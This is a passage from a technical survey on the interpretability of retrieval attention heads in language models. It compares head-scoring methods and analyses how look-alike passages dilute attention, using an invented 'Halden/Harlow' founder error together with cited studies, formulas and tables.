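The needle test has a more serious limitation for this purpose. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose needles unrelated to the surrounding text. A head could do well by attending to whichever sentence seems out of place, and no other sentence offers a plausible answer. A high retrieval score therefore shows that a head can find a sentence and copy it, but not that it would choose the Halden sentence over the Harlow one.

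Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, looked for heads in more realistic material, where the other passages resemble the right one. They also changed what the score measures. Instead of checking which token a head copies, they measured how much attention the question's tokens pay to the passage that holds the answer. For a head $h$, a question $q$ and a passage $d$,

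$$
\text{QRscore}_h(q,d)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t_q\in q}\;\sum_{t_d\in d}A_h^{t_q\to t_d}
$$

where $A_h^{t_q\to t_d}$ is the head's attention weight from a question token to a passage token. The researchers averaged this over 70 questions about long chat histories. They needed to know only which passage was the right one, not the answer itself.

Here is the calculation for one invented head on the Halden question, ignoring the question mark.

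| Question word | Attention to the Halden sentence | Attention to the Harlow sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Who | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| founded | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Halden | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Observatory | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Only the word "Halden" distinguishes the two passages. If the head did not distinguish the two names and gave each sentence 0.40 of its attention from that word, its score for the right passage would drop only from 0.28 to 0.22, but the difference between its scores for the two passages would fall to zero. An investigator should therefore also compute the score for the look-alike and select heads by the difference.

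Zhang and colleagues found that their method and the retrieval score mostly select different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two lists of 32 heads had only 8 in common. Masking the 32 query-focused heads that their method selected made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the 32 heads selected by the retrieval score did much less damage, even though that method uses the same kind of test to choose heads. They report that both the new score and the more natural data contributed to the improvement.

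The heads are also good at ranking passages. On the chat histories, the attention of 16 selected heads placed 91.8% of the relevant passages in the top ten, compared with 85.3% for a method that uses every head and 79.2% for the best separate search model. These heads distinguish relevant passages from others on the same kinds of subject, but the test did not use passages that differed by one name.

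However, the score only measures attention from the question tokens. A head that attends from those tokens to the Halden sentence may do nothing at the final "by", where the model chooses the name. The score also doesn't measure what the head does with the text it attends to. And it only works if the question comes after the passages, since a token cannot attend to later ones. If the prompt puts the question first, the investigator would have to repeat it at the end, which might itself remove the error.

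### What a head writes

A head can attend to the right sentence without contributing to the answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates this with two heads that attend to the words "Eiffel Tower" in the needle when the answer is "Yuki". The first head gives these words an attention weight of 0.30 but adds nothing to the logit for "Yuki". The second gives them a weight of 0.08 and adds 1.3 to that logit. An attention-based score would rank the first head higher.

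Their method measures the addition directly. For each earlier token $j$, the head's contribution to the logit of the correct answer $y$ is

$$
\phi_j = u_y^{\top}\,\big(a_j\,W_O\,v_j\big)
$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ the value vector, $W_O$ the matrix that turns the head's output into an addition to the residual stream, and $u_y$ the vector that converts the residual stream into a logit for $y$. The head's score adds up the contributions from the $n$ needle tokens and subtracts what an equally long stretch of the other text contributes on average:

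$$
S=\sum_{j\in\text{needle}}\phi_j-\frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\notin\text{needle}}\phi_j
$$

In the paper's worked example, the needle takes up 12 of the prompt's 3,000 tokens. The needle adds 4.7 to the logit for "Yuki", and the rest of the text adds 58.3, or 0.23 per 12 tokens. The head's score is the difference, about 4.5. Subtracting the rest of the text's contribution removes heads that make "Yuki" more likely regardless of where they look. The final score averages over only the tokens of correct answers.

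Gema and colleagues tested this on NoLiMa, whose questions share little wording with the needle. The top head by retrieval score averaged 0.97 on the ordinary needle test but only 0.03 on NoLiMa. The low score is surprising because the sentence NoLiMa hides contains the character's name. It suggests that the heads' strongest attention mostly fell on other words, such as the landmark. So even when the answer is a name in the passage, a search based only on attention to the name may miss the heads that supply it.

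They then disabled heads by replacing each head's query with an average one, so that its attention no longer depended on the text. Qwen3-8B started at 0.401 on a 0-to-1 measure of how much of the reference answer the output reproduces. Disabling the top five heads by logit contribution lowered this to 0.321, while disabling the top five by the ordinary retrieval score left it at 0.406. Disabling the top 50 by each ranking gave 0.000 and 0.292, respectively. Disabling random heads made little difference. The model could still do arithmetic and recall facts it had learned in training.

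About half of that advantage comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text, not from measuring what the heads write. When the researchers kept this comparison but replaced the logit contribution with plain attention, disabling 50 heads gave 0.148. On Gemma-3-27B, disabling the 20 heads chosen by plain attention did more damage than disabling the 20 chosen by the full method (0.118 against 0.369). Across the six models, the logit contribution mostly made the results more consistent.

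The method scores contributions only to the correct name, which is a drawback for the Halden error. The table shows four invented heads at the final "by". Each of the first three adds 4 to a name's logit when it attends fully to that name, as in the earlier example. The fourth matches well but has a negative copying score, so its full attention subtracts 2 from the logit.

| Head | Attention to "Moe" | Attention to "Lang" | Added to "Moe" | Added to "Lang" | Effect on the logit difference |
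|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.705 | 0.259 | 2.82 | 1.04 | +1.78 |
| B | 0.468 | 0.468 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 0 |
| C | 0.259 | 0.705 | 1.04 | 2.82 | −1.78 |
| D | 0.100 | 0.800 | −0.20 | −1.60 | +1.40 |

Head C pushes the model towards "Lang" more than any other head, but it also contributes positively to "Moe", so Gema's method would count it as a helpful retrieval head. Head D attends to "Lang" more than any other head, so an investigator who looked only at attention would blame it first, although it makes the right answer more likely. The last column shows that head C favours the wrong name and head D the right one. Computing it only requires replacing $u_y$ in Gema's method with $u_{\text{Moe}}-u_{\text{Lang}}$, the difference between the vectors for the two names.

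Gema and colleagues warn that related material elsewhere in the prompt can lower a head's score, because it raises the amount subtracted. The effect would be small for a single look-alike in a long prompt. In their example, attention to everything outside the needle is multiplied by 12/2,988, or about 0.004, before it is subtracted. It is better to subtract attention to the look-alike passage alone than the average over all other text.

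The score also follows only the direct path from a head to the output, so it can miss a head whose output matters because a later layer uses it. On Qwen3-8B, only two of the top ten heads by this score were also in the top ten from a test that inserts one head's output into a different run. The researchers therefore recommend treating the top heads as a group and not claiming that each one matters individually.

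### Which heads are active at one word

All three methods average over many tokens, but the wrong answer depends on a single token. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the retrieval criterion separately at each step of the answer. A head scores 1 at a step if it attends most strongly to a needle token identical to the token the model is about to write, and 0 otherwise. The needles were random character strings, so the models could not have learned them in training.

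In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads scored 1 at each step, and 238 of the 1,024 heads did so at least once. The set of heads changed from token to token. Lin and colleagues measured the overlap between consecutive steps using the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. It averaged 0.28, where 1 would mean identical sets.

They also compared the heads active at each step with the 20 heads that had the highest average retrieval scores. The similarity was 0.35, and the highest possible value for sets of 13 and 20 heads is 0.65, so roughly 8 or 9 of the 13 active heads were on the list. When the researchers lengthened the list to 100 heads, the similarity fell to 0.12, but the highest possible value also fell, to 0.13, so the longer list contained nearly all the active heads. The researchers instead conclude that a fixed list misses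 much of what happens at each step, and they interpret the drop to 0.12 as even poorer coverage. A list of the top 100 heads by average score, a tenth of the model's heads, is likely to include almost all of those that copy at "by".

Masking the heads active at each step hurt performance on the needle test far more than masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list. Masking the 20 strongest active heads reduced accuracy from 1.0 to 0.0. Other heads, including an average of 4.5 to 7 of the top 20, took over some of the copying, but this did not restore the correct answer.

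The design of the comparison favours the per-step heads. Lin and colleagues first let the model choose its next token, then masked the heads that had attended to that token. A fixed list always includes some heads that are doing something else at that step. The result shows that the heads on a fixed list are not interchangeable, but it is weaker evidence on whether a head that is active at one step has a special role there.

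When the model writes "Lang", both the per-step score and the original retrieval score give every head a zero, because "Lang" is not in the evidence passage. Treating the look-alike passage as the needle fixes this, since a head then scores 1 if it attended to "Lang" in the Harlow sentence when the model wrote "Lang". The result is a short list of heads that may have copied the error. It would include head D from the table, because the per-step score does not measure what a head writes either.

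### Whether a list of heads carries over

Finding heads takes some work, so it would be convenient to reuse a published list. How far this is possible depends on what changes.

In a given model, the retrieval heads found on one question-answering task are largely the same as those found on another. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, fine-tuned two models on tasks with 32,000-token texts and compared the retrieval scores of all their heads. A similarity of 1 means the scores follow the same pattern on both tasks. The table gives each task's similarity to one where the model answers a question from one of many documents.

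| Other task | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question that needs several documents | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Writing the number of the document that supports a statement | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Attending to the supporting text while writing that number | 0.15 | 0.26 |

The first row is the most relevant to the Halden error, and it is encouraging. The other two rows suggest that a model uses partly different heads to write a citation than to write the answer, which adds to the earlier doubts about citations as evidence. However, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models separately for each task, which may have made the heads differ more.

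The same study also shows why finding the right heads may not explain an error. Models fine-tuned on artificial data often had many of the same retrieval heads as models fine-tuned on real data, but did worse. For one such model, inserting the outputs of the shared heads from the better model raised the score from 0.48 to 0.73, compared with 0.50 for random retrieval heads. One explanation the researchers offer is that earlier layers passed the heads different information. If so, the right heads were present but received poor information about what to copy, much like the name movers that copied "John" when other heads misdirected them.

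A list of heads made on one model is of little use for another. Wu and colleagues found correlations between −0.02 and 0.04 for models from different families. The correlations are low partly because the comparison matched heads by number, and the numbering is arbitrary, so head 19 of layer 16 in one model has no particular counterpart in another. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues ran a better test in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, using eight fact-extraction tasks based on US company filings and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they found the query-focused heads, disabled them and measured accuracy on all eight tasks.

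Within each model, disabling one task's heads damaged the other tasks too, which fits Zhao's result. Between models, the damage a task's heads caused in one model explained only 2 to 15% of the variation in another. How easily a task collapsed was more consistent, with 18 to 59% of the variation shared. So if founders are hard to extract in one model, they may well be hard to extract in another, but the investigator still has to find the heads again in each new model.

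*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) reports that retraining the same model from a different random start changes its heads more than it changes the residual stream.

Which heads copy the answer also depends on the kind of answer. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) found that models which process sound and images used largely the same heads for a string of digits whether the digits were spoken or shown, but a partly different set for another kind of target. A needle test for the Halden error should therefore use surnames as targets instead of the codes and random strings common in published tests.

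### Which score to use for a wrong-passage error

For the Halden error, the most useful score is the logit contribution, measured on the difference between the two names and only at the token where they diverge. For each head, it is

$$
D_h=\sum_j a_j\,(u_{\text{Moe}}-u_{\text{Lang}})^{\top}\,W_O\,v_j
$$

A negative $D_h$ means that the head pushes the model towards "Lang". Summing the terms separately for each passage shows where that push comes from. A head that copies "Lang" from the Harlow sentence gets most of its negative total from that sentence. If most of the total comes from the question or the first tokens of the prompt instead, the head is not copying from the look-alike, even if its retrieval score is high.

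The ordinary retrieval score is still a good way to narrow the search. It takes little compute, and Wu and colleagues found that the ranking of heads stabilised after a few tests. The investigator can run it on prompts that the model answers correctly, with surnames as answers and look-alikes among the other passages, and keep the top 100 heads or so. $D_h$ is still worth calculating for every head, because this takes only one run of the model per prompt. A head with a large negative $D_h$ that is missing from the list is probably doing something other than retrieval. For example, some heads favour any word already in the prompt, and these need a separate test.

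Telling a head that matches the wrong passage from one that just promotes "Lang" takes all four versions of the earlier test, with the founders exchanged and the sentences in either order, rather than one failing prompt. If a head contributes towards the founder of Harlow whichever name that is, it is matching the wrong passage. If it contributes towards "Lang" even when Lang founded Halden, it is promoting that name regardless of the passage. If it contributes towards the founder in whichever sentence comes second, it is responding to order.

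The query-focused score measures attention from the question's tokens, which is useful when the heads at "by" all seem to be following signals from earlier in the model. If the question's tokens already attend more to the Harlow sentence than to the Halden one, the confusion began before the model started its answer. It can then be worth looking at heads that the scores in this section are not good at finding, such as those that control where the copying heads attend. These heads write information about where to attend instead of names, so they add little directly to the logit of "Moe" or "Lang". The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small are an example.

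## Measuring how much attention a look-alike passage takes

After listing the heads that copy a name at the final "by", the investigator measures how those heads divide their attention between the Halden sentence and its rivals. The attention margin is how far the Halden sentence's score exceeds a rival's before softmax. The evidence mass is the share of attention the Halden sentence receives after softmax, which falls as rivals accumulate even if every margin stays the same.

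### From a margin to a share of attention

Suppose that a head faces $n$ rivals and the evidence outscores each of them by the same margin $m$. For every unit the evidence contributes to the softmax, each rival contributes $e^{-m}$, so

$$
\text{evidence mass}=\frac{1}{1+n\,e^{-m}}
$$

With a margin of 2, each rival contributes 0.135.

| Rivals | Evidence mass | Attention on each rival |
|---|---|---|
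| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Ten rival passages together take more than half of the attention, but that alone doesn't produce a wrong name. If they name ten different founders, each founder gets about 0.06 and "Moe" still gets 0.43. If all ten name Lang as the founder of some other observatory, "Lang" gets 0.57. Assuming again that full attention adds 4 to a logit, the head adds 1.47 more to "Moe" than to any single rival in the first case, and 0.60 more to "Lang" than to "Moe" in the second.

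A wrong name gets more total attention than the right one once more than $e^m$ rivals carry it, where $m$ is the margin. That takes three rivals at a margin of 1, eight at a margin of 2 and 21 at a margin of 3. A retriever that returns several overlapping chunks of the same page could supply such repeats without anyone noticing.

This arithmetic assumes a single head whose output affects the logits linearly, so a name's logit rises in proportion to the attention on it. In a real model, many heads contribute, some lower the logit of the name they attend to, and later layers process the result. The numbers indicate the direction of a head's effect, but they can't be used to predict how often the model will be wrong.

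When the margin is 0, the formula becomes $1/(n+1)$, the guessing rate for same-key rivals, so a steep fall in accuracy is not enough to show that attention is the cause.

### Measuring a whole passage

A passage has many tokens, and the way an investigator combines their scores affects the result. Suppose a head gives "Moe" a score of 6, "Lang" a score of 4 and every other word in the two seven-word sentences a score of 0. The average score is 0.86 for the Halden sentence and 0.57 for the Harlow sentence, a margin of only 0.29. But the head gives the Halden sentence 6.8 times as much attention as the Harlow sentence, because softmax depends mostly on the highest scores. The logarithm of that ratio is 1.9, close to the margin of 2 between the two names. It is safer to add up the attention on each passage and then take the logarithm of the ratio than to average the scores.

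Heads also often put much of their attention on the first token of the prompt, where it has little effect. A head with an evidence mass of 0.20 favours "Moe" if "Lang" gets 0.05 and the first token gets most of the rest, but it favours "Lang" if "Lang" gets 0.70. So the investigator should record the attention on the evidence, on each rival and on the first token, and then add up the attention on rivals that give the same name.

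### What a few related passages do

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) made the most direct published measurement of margins in *The First Drop of Ink*. They hid a Wikipedia passage containing the answer among distractors and varied the share of hard distractors while keeping the prompt's length fixed. Hard distractors were passages that BM25 ranked as relevant to the question but that did not contain the answer. Easy distractors repeated a filler text about green grass and blue sky or, in a second version, were random Wikipedia passages.

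If a share $p$ of the distractors is hard, the attention on the correct passage is

$$
\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1+(1-p)\,a+p\,b+c},\qquad a=N e^{-\Delta_e},\quad b=N e^{-\Delta_h}
$$

Here $N$ is the number of distractor passages, $\Delta_e$ and $\Delta_h$ are the margins over easy and hard distractors, and $c$ is the contribution of the question and instructions. Gao and colleagues count distractor tokens instead of passages, but their derivation leaves out the length of the correct passage, so it underestimates the attention on that passage by a factor of up to about a hundred. Counting passages of equal length corrects this, and the curve still bends the same way.

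Their illustration uses 100 distractors, with scores of 9 for the correct passage, 8 for a hard distractor and 1 for an easy one. Leaving out $c$, the formula gives these values:

| Hard distractors among the 100 | Attention on the correct passage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

Replacing an easy distractor with a hard one adds the same amount to the denominator each time, about 0.37 here. This takes away a quarter of the attention when the denominator is close to 1, but has little effect once the denominator has reached 20. The curve has this shape whenever hard distractors score higher than easy ones.

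To find out whether real margins differ that much, the researchers selected retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly the question's tokens attend to the correct passage. They used scores before softmax, because at 128,000 tokens many attention weights were too small for the computer to represent. They chose the heads using 50 questions and measured them on another 150. The margin was about 7 to 10 over easy distractors and about 2 to 3 over hard ones. The average gap between the two margins was 5.83, so a hard token gets about 340 times the weight of an easy one. If a tenth of the distractors are hard, they take 97% of the attention that goes to distractors.

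The gap narrowed from 8.0 when 1% of the distractors were hard to 4.1 when 90% were. Gao and colleagues argue that this makes the early fall steeper, since the first hard distractors have the greatest advantage over the filler. However, they selected the heads again for each percentage of hard distractors, so some of the change may come from measuring different heads.

Accuracy also fell most at the start. These are the percentages of correct answers on real questions from Google users, with 128,000 tokens of context and easy filler making up the rest:

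| Share of hard distractors | 0% | 1% | 10% | 40% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 | 35.0 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 23.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 66.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 69.0 | 45.5 | 41.0 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 82.0 | 77.5 |

Between half and four fifths of each model's total loss came as the share of hard passages rose from zero to 10%. But in a prompt this long, 10% is about a hundred passages and 1% is about ten. With ten hard passages, the smallest model lost 20 points and the other three lost very little. Each figure is based on 200 questions, so differences of two or three points could be noise. At 4,000 tokens, where 10% is about three passages, Llama-3.1-8B lost nothing.

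The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell far less than the formula predicts for its attention to the correct passage. With 1,000 distractor passages and margins in the middle of the measured ranges, the formula gives an evidence mass of 0.83 when no distractors are hard, 0.49 when 1% are, 0.11 when 10% are and 0.01 when all are. The model still answered 62% of the questions correctly when all the distractors were hard. It may have known some of the answers from training. Another possible reason, as in the arithmetic for ten founders, is that hundreds of related passages take attention away from the correct one but spread it over many different words, so often no wrong answer gets enough attention to outweigh the correct one.

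For someone investigating the Halden error, the main limit is that the hard passages were about related subjects and did not copy the correct passage's template. An example would be a page about the Halden Observatory's telescope that names no founder. A sentence with the same template might score closer to the evidence because the phrase matches, or further from it because the key name differs. The margin of 2 to 3 doesn't show which, so the investigator has to measure it in the model that made the error.

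### The strongest of many rivals

So far, all the rivals of one kind have had the same score. In practice their scores vary, and the more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them comes close to the evidence. Ghaffari and colleagues based a theorem on this. They assume that:

- the $N$ rivals' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$
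- the evidence never scores above $\gamma$
- whenever the evidence mass is below some threshold $\rho$, the model is right no more often than a base rate $a_0$

Under these assumptions, accuracy has an upper limit:

$$
q=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma+\tau\log(1/\rho-1)}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \text{accuracy}\;\le\; a_0+(1-a_0)\,q^{N}
$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normal draw falls less than $x$ standard deviations above the mean, and $\tau$ is the softmax temperature, normally 1. The proof uses the strongest rival, which can push the evidence mass below $\rho$ by itself if its score is high enough. Each rival stays below that score with probability $q$, so all $N$ of them do with probability $q^N$.

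Suppose the threshold is one half, which removes the logarithm, the base rate is 0, and the evidence scores three standard deviations above the average rival. A single rival then outscores the evidence with probability 0.00135. Accuracy can be at most $0.99865^{100}=0.87$ with 100 rivals and 0.26 with 1,000. To keep accuracy high, the margin must grow slowly with the number of rivals, roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. This is 3.0 standard deviations for 100 rivals, 3.7 for 1,000 and 5.3 for a million.

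This margin is the distance from the average rival, not from a particular one like the Harlow sentence. $N$ counts only rivals that can score near the evidence, so a long prompt with few look-alikes has a small $N$.

The limit can be far too high because it ignores all rivals but the strongest. If one standard deviation equals one unit of score, 100 rivals contribute a total of about 165 to the softmax denominator, while the evidence contributes 20. The evidence mass is then about 0.11, well below the threshold, although the theorem still allows 87% accuracy. The assumption about the threshold can also be too strict. In the example with ten different founders, "Moe" received less than half of the attention but still more than any other name.

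Ghaffari and colleagues checked their assumptions on Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. They hid a sentence with a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 filler sentences, using ten prompts for each size. For every head, they added up the attention on each filler sentence, took the logarithm and standardised the results. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the highest standardised score should be near $\sqrt{2\log N}$.

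| Filler sentences | Predicted highest score | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.45 | 2.31 | 2.29 |
| 50 | 2.80 | 4.18 | 2.63 |
| 100 | 3.04 | 3.02 | 2.96 |

Five of the six values are close to the prediction, but the assumptions behind it did not hold exactly. Both models produced extreme scores more often than a normal distribution would, and Gemma's scores failed tests for normality at every size. The scores of neighbouring sentences were also related, in Llama from 50 sentences upward and in Gemma at 100. Attention depended on a sentence's position as well as its content. The researchers therefore call the theorem a baseline for diagnosis, not a calibrated prediction for these models.

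The checks cover less than the theorem does. The filler sentences were not look-alikes, and the analysis pooled all heads, most of which have nothing to do with retrieval. It described the distribution of the rivals' scores but not how far above them the evidence scored, and that gap determines the limit on accuracy. Gemma also gave the right code in all 30 prompts.

### Attention and error in the same run

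Neither of these studies asked whether the evidence mass in a particular prompt predicts the error in that prompt. Liu did, in 126,473 trials on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each trial compared versions of one prompt asking for the secret code of the river:

- a short version with nothing but the evidence and the question
- a version with neutral filler, which was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence
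- a version with competing filler, which stated other codes in the evidence's template
- a version that hid the filler from attention but left the evidence as far from the question as before

The evidence was in the same position in all the long versions. The loss is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the correct code's probability fell from the short version to the long one. A loss of 0.7 means the probability halved, and a loss of 2.3 means it fell to a tenth.

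Liu picked the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short version. The evidence mass in the other versions is the attention from the question's last token to the evidence, averaged over those eight heads. The table covers prompts of up to 2,048 tokens. Its last two columns show how much of the variation in loss a straight-line fit accounts for, using the logarithm of either the evidence mass or the prompt's length.

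| Model | Mean loss, no same-key rival | Mean loss, at least one | Explained by evidence mass | Explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.175 | 1.812 | 35% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.020 | 2.238 | 58% | 5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.022 | 1.381 | 41% | 7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.058 | 2.796 | 35% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.344 | 3.239 | 45% | 8% |

Same-key rivals account for most of the loss. Accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without a same-key rival and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because $k$ same-key rivals leave $k+1$ equally good codes. The best a model can do on average is to split the probability evenly over them, which gives a loss of $\log(k+1)$. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

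| Same-key rivals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | 0.03 | 1.37 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.26 | 3.45 |
| Unavoidable loss | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 | at least 1.95 |

The measured loss is nearly twice the unavoidable loss in most columns, so the model gave one of the codes more probability than the others, and that code was often wrong.

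The Halden prompt has a same-format rival, and rivals of this kind have much milder effects. Liu added up to five distractors that shared the template but never the key, and their number explained at most 0.3% of the variation in loss. Prompts with competing filler but no same-key rival are probably a harder test. At 512 tokens, the filler contained 0.8 same-key rivals on average, with keys drawn evenly from 51 nouns, which implies about 40 filler statements per prompt. Nearly half of these prompts happened to have no same-key rival, and most of the low-loss cases must come from them. So even very small models could apparently pick the river's code out of about 40 others in the same template.

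That experiment can't show what same-format rivals do in prompts of 4,096 tokens or more, because every competing prompt that long contained at least one same-key rival. The keys were also ordinary nouns, which are easier to tell apart than Halden and Harlow, and Enouen and Galhotra found that models make more errors as keys overlap.

The evidence mass fell from between 0.51 and 0.77 in the short versions to between 0.17 and 0.31 with competing filler. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, halving the evidence mass was associated with the correct code being about 4.7 times less probable. However, the loss in that model stayed near zero until the evidence mass dropped to about 0.35, then rose steeply. The other models have different turning points. Liu also did not remove the effect of attention on the first token from the 0.35 value, so it can't serve as a threshold for other heads.

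The 35 to 58% mostly describes prompts that contradict themselves. A same-key rival takes attention from the evidence and also contradicts the answer, so attention to the evidence and confidence in the answer would fall together even if attention didn't affect the choice. The number of same-key rivals explained at most 4 percentage points of the variation beyond what the evidence mass explained. Among prompts without a same-key rival, the evidence mass explained only 2 to 10%, partly because there was little loss to explain. When the rival shares only the format, the evidence mass alone is therefore unlikely to separate right answers from wrong ones. Comparing "Moe" with "Lang" in each head is likely to be more informative.

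### Whether length matters by itself

The two studies seem to disagree about length. Gao and colleagues conclude that when filtering out distractors helps, most of the gain comes from the shorter prompt. Liu found that neutral text barely lowers accuracy. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy with neutral filler stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 up to 32,000 tokens, while competing filler of the same length lowered it to between 0.11 and 0.21. Three of the other models also lost almost no accuracy with neutral filler up to 4,000 tokens. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, whose accuracy was 0.91 at 2,048 tokens.

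Gao and colleagues base their conclusion on experiments that shortened prompts from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They removed only hard distractors from a prompt that started with 80% hard distractors, and only random Wikipedia passages from one that started with 80% random passages. Accuracy rose about equally in both until 47,000 tokens remained. Removing hard distractors clearly worked better only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up just 3% of that prompt. In another experiment, they removed both kinds in proportion, keeping the hard share at 20, 50 or 80%. Accuracy rose along nearly the same curve for all three shares.

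The proportional experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, because it also removes hard distractors. At a 50% share, they shrink from about 65,000 tokens to about 13,000. Under the researchers' formula, cutting the distractors to a fifth gives the evidence roughly five times as much attention.

The prompt that lost only random passages is better evidence for an effect of length, because its hard distractors stayed at about 26,000 tokens throughout. But random Wikipedia passages are not neutral. They contain names, dates and places that could pass for answers. The same paper's accuracy tables include prompts with no hard distractors at all, and there the type of filler matters a great deal. These are the results for the same questions as before:

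| Model | Repeated filler, 4,000 tokens | Repeated filler, 128,000 | Random passages, 4,000 | Random passages, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.0 | 55.5 | 75.0 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 87.0 | 88.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5 | 68.0 | 78.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93.0 | 91.5 | 94.0 | 91.5 |

For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B, 124,000 extra tokens of repeated filler lowered scores by two points or less, which agrees with Liu. The other two models lost 16 to 21 points, so length alone did hurt them, but random passages lowered their scores at least twice as much. The task also matters. On questions that need two documents, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.5 to 70.0 even with repeated filler, whereas looking up a code in a sentence that the prompt has begun to repeat is among the easiest retrieval tasks. Most of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in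 what each study used as harmless text, prompt length and question difficulty. Repantis and colleagues held length fixed and recovered only part of the loss by weakening the competitors, which is compatible with either account.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argued earlier for a pure length effect. They put up to 30,000 tokens between a problem and its question and hid those tokens from attention, but still counted their positions. The model could see the same text as in the short prompt, only further apart. Llama-3 and Mistral still lost between 7.9 and 50 points on arithmetic, mathematics, multiple-choice and coding problems.

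Liu repeated this masking on the multiple-choice test with two models and found losses of 11 to 18 points. Liu then applied it to the code-retrieval task and added a control that Du and colleagues did not have, in which the same filler stayed visible. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B had an accuracy of 0.52 with random numbers hidden and lost almost nothing with them visible. Hiding text creates a long gap in the token positions, which a model would not encounter in training, and the gap seems to do more harm than the text. Visible padding can also lower accuracy. At 4,096 tokens, blank space lowered the same model's multiple-choice score from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text lowered it to 57.5%.

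Du and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B could still copy out 970 of 1,000 long multiple-choice problems without a mistake, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. The model had found the right text and then failed to reason with it. This is different from the failure that produces "Lang", though it may also be real.

Prompt length may affect newer and larger models less. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) shortened long prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 without removing the answer. This hurt none of the models, and it clearly helped only the smaller Claude models, on one test of reasoning over long texts, when three quarters of the prompt was removed. Cutting the middle of the prompt without checking its contents hurt every model, mostly because it deleted the answer. Shortening a failing Halden prompt to see whether the error disappears is therefore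 a useful test only if the Halden sentence stays in.

### Changing the scores instead of reading them

The margins in Gao and colleagues and the evidence mass in Liu are both correlational, so the low attention on the evidence could be a by-product of a mix-up in an earlier layer.

Gao and colleagues divided all attention scores by 0.9, which widens every margin. With ten rivals, a margin of 2 becomes 2.22 and the evidence mass rises from 0.43 to 0.48. But accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. They suggest that the model had learned to work with the original scores. The change also affected every head in every layer, including those that have nothing to do with retrieval, so the result is a poor test of whether attention on the evidence matters.

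In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read a question and a collection of documents and reply with the relevant document's number. As the collection grew, the relevant document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. On one set of web search questions, the model picked the right document 95.8% of the time from 500 documents but 0.2% of the time from 10,000. Individual heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, but that document received too little attention for their correct matches to be useful.

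Gollapudi and colleagues then multiplied the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents and limited how many documents some layers could attend to. The success rate on the 10,000 documents rose to 20.0%, about the same as a conventional search model trained on the same data. The factor widens the margin as competing documents accumulate, which the theorem of Ghaffari and colleagues also requires.

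*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on following a path through a list of connections, one step at a time. As the list grew, accuracy per step fell from over 90% to about 20%. Retrieval heads still ranked the right connection among the top 5% at most steps, but attention on it dropped sharply. The paper's method uses the retrieval heads to pick out the important tokens at each step, then adds the same bonus to only those tokens' attention scores in every head. Without further training, this improved Qwen3-8B's results on two long-context tests by up to 25% in relative terms.

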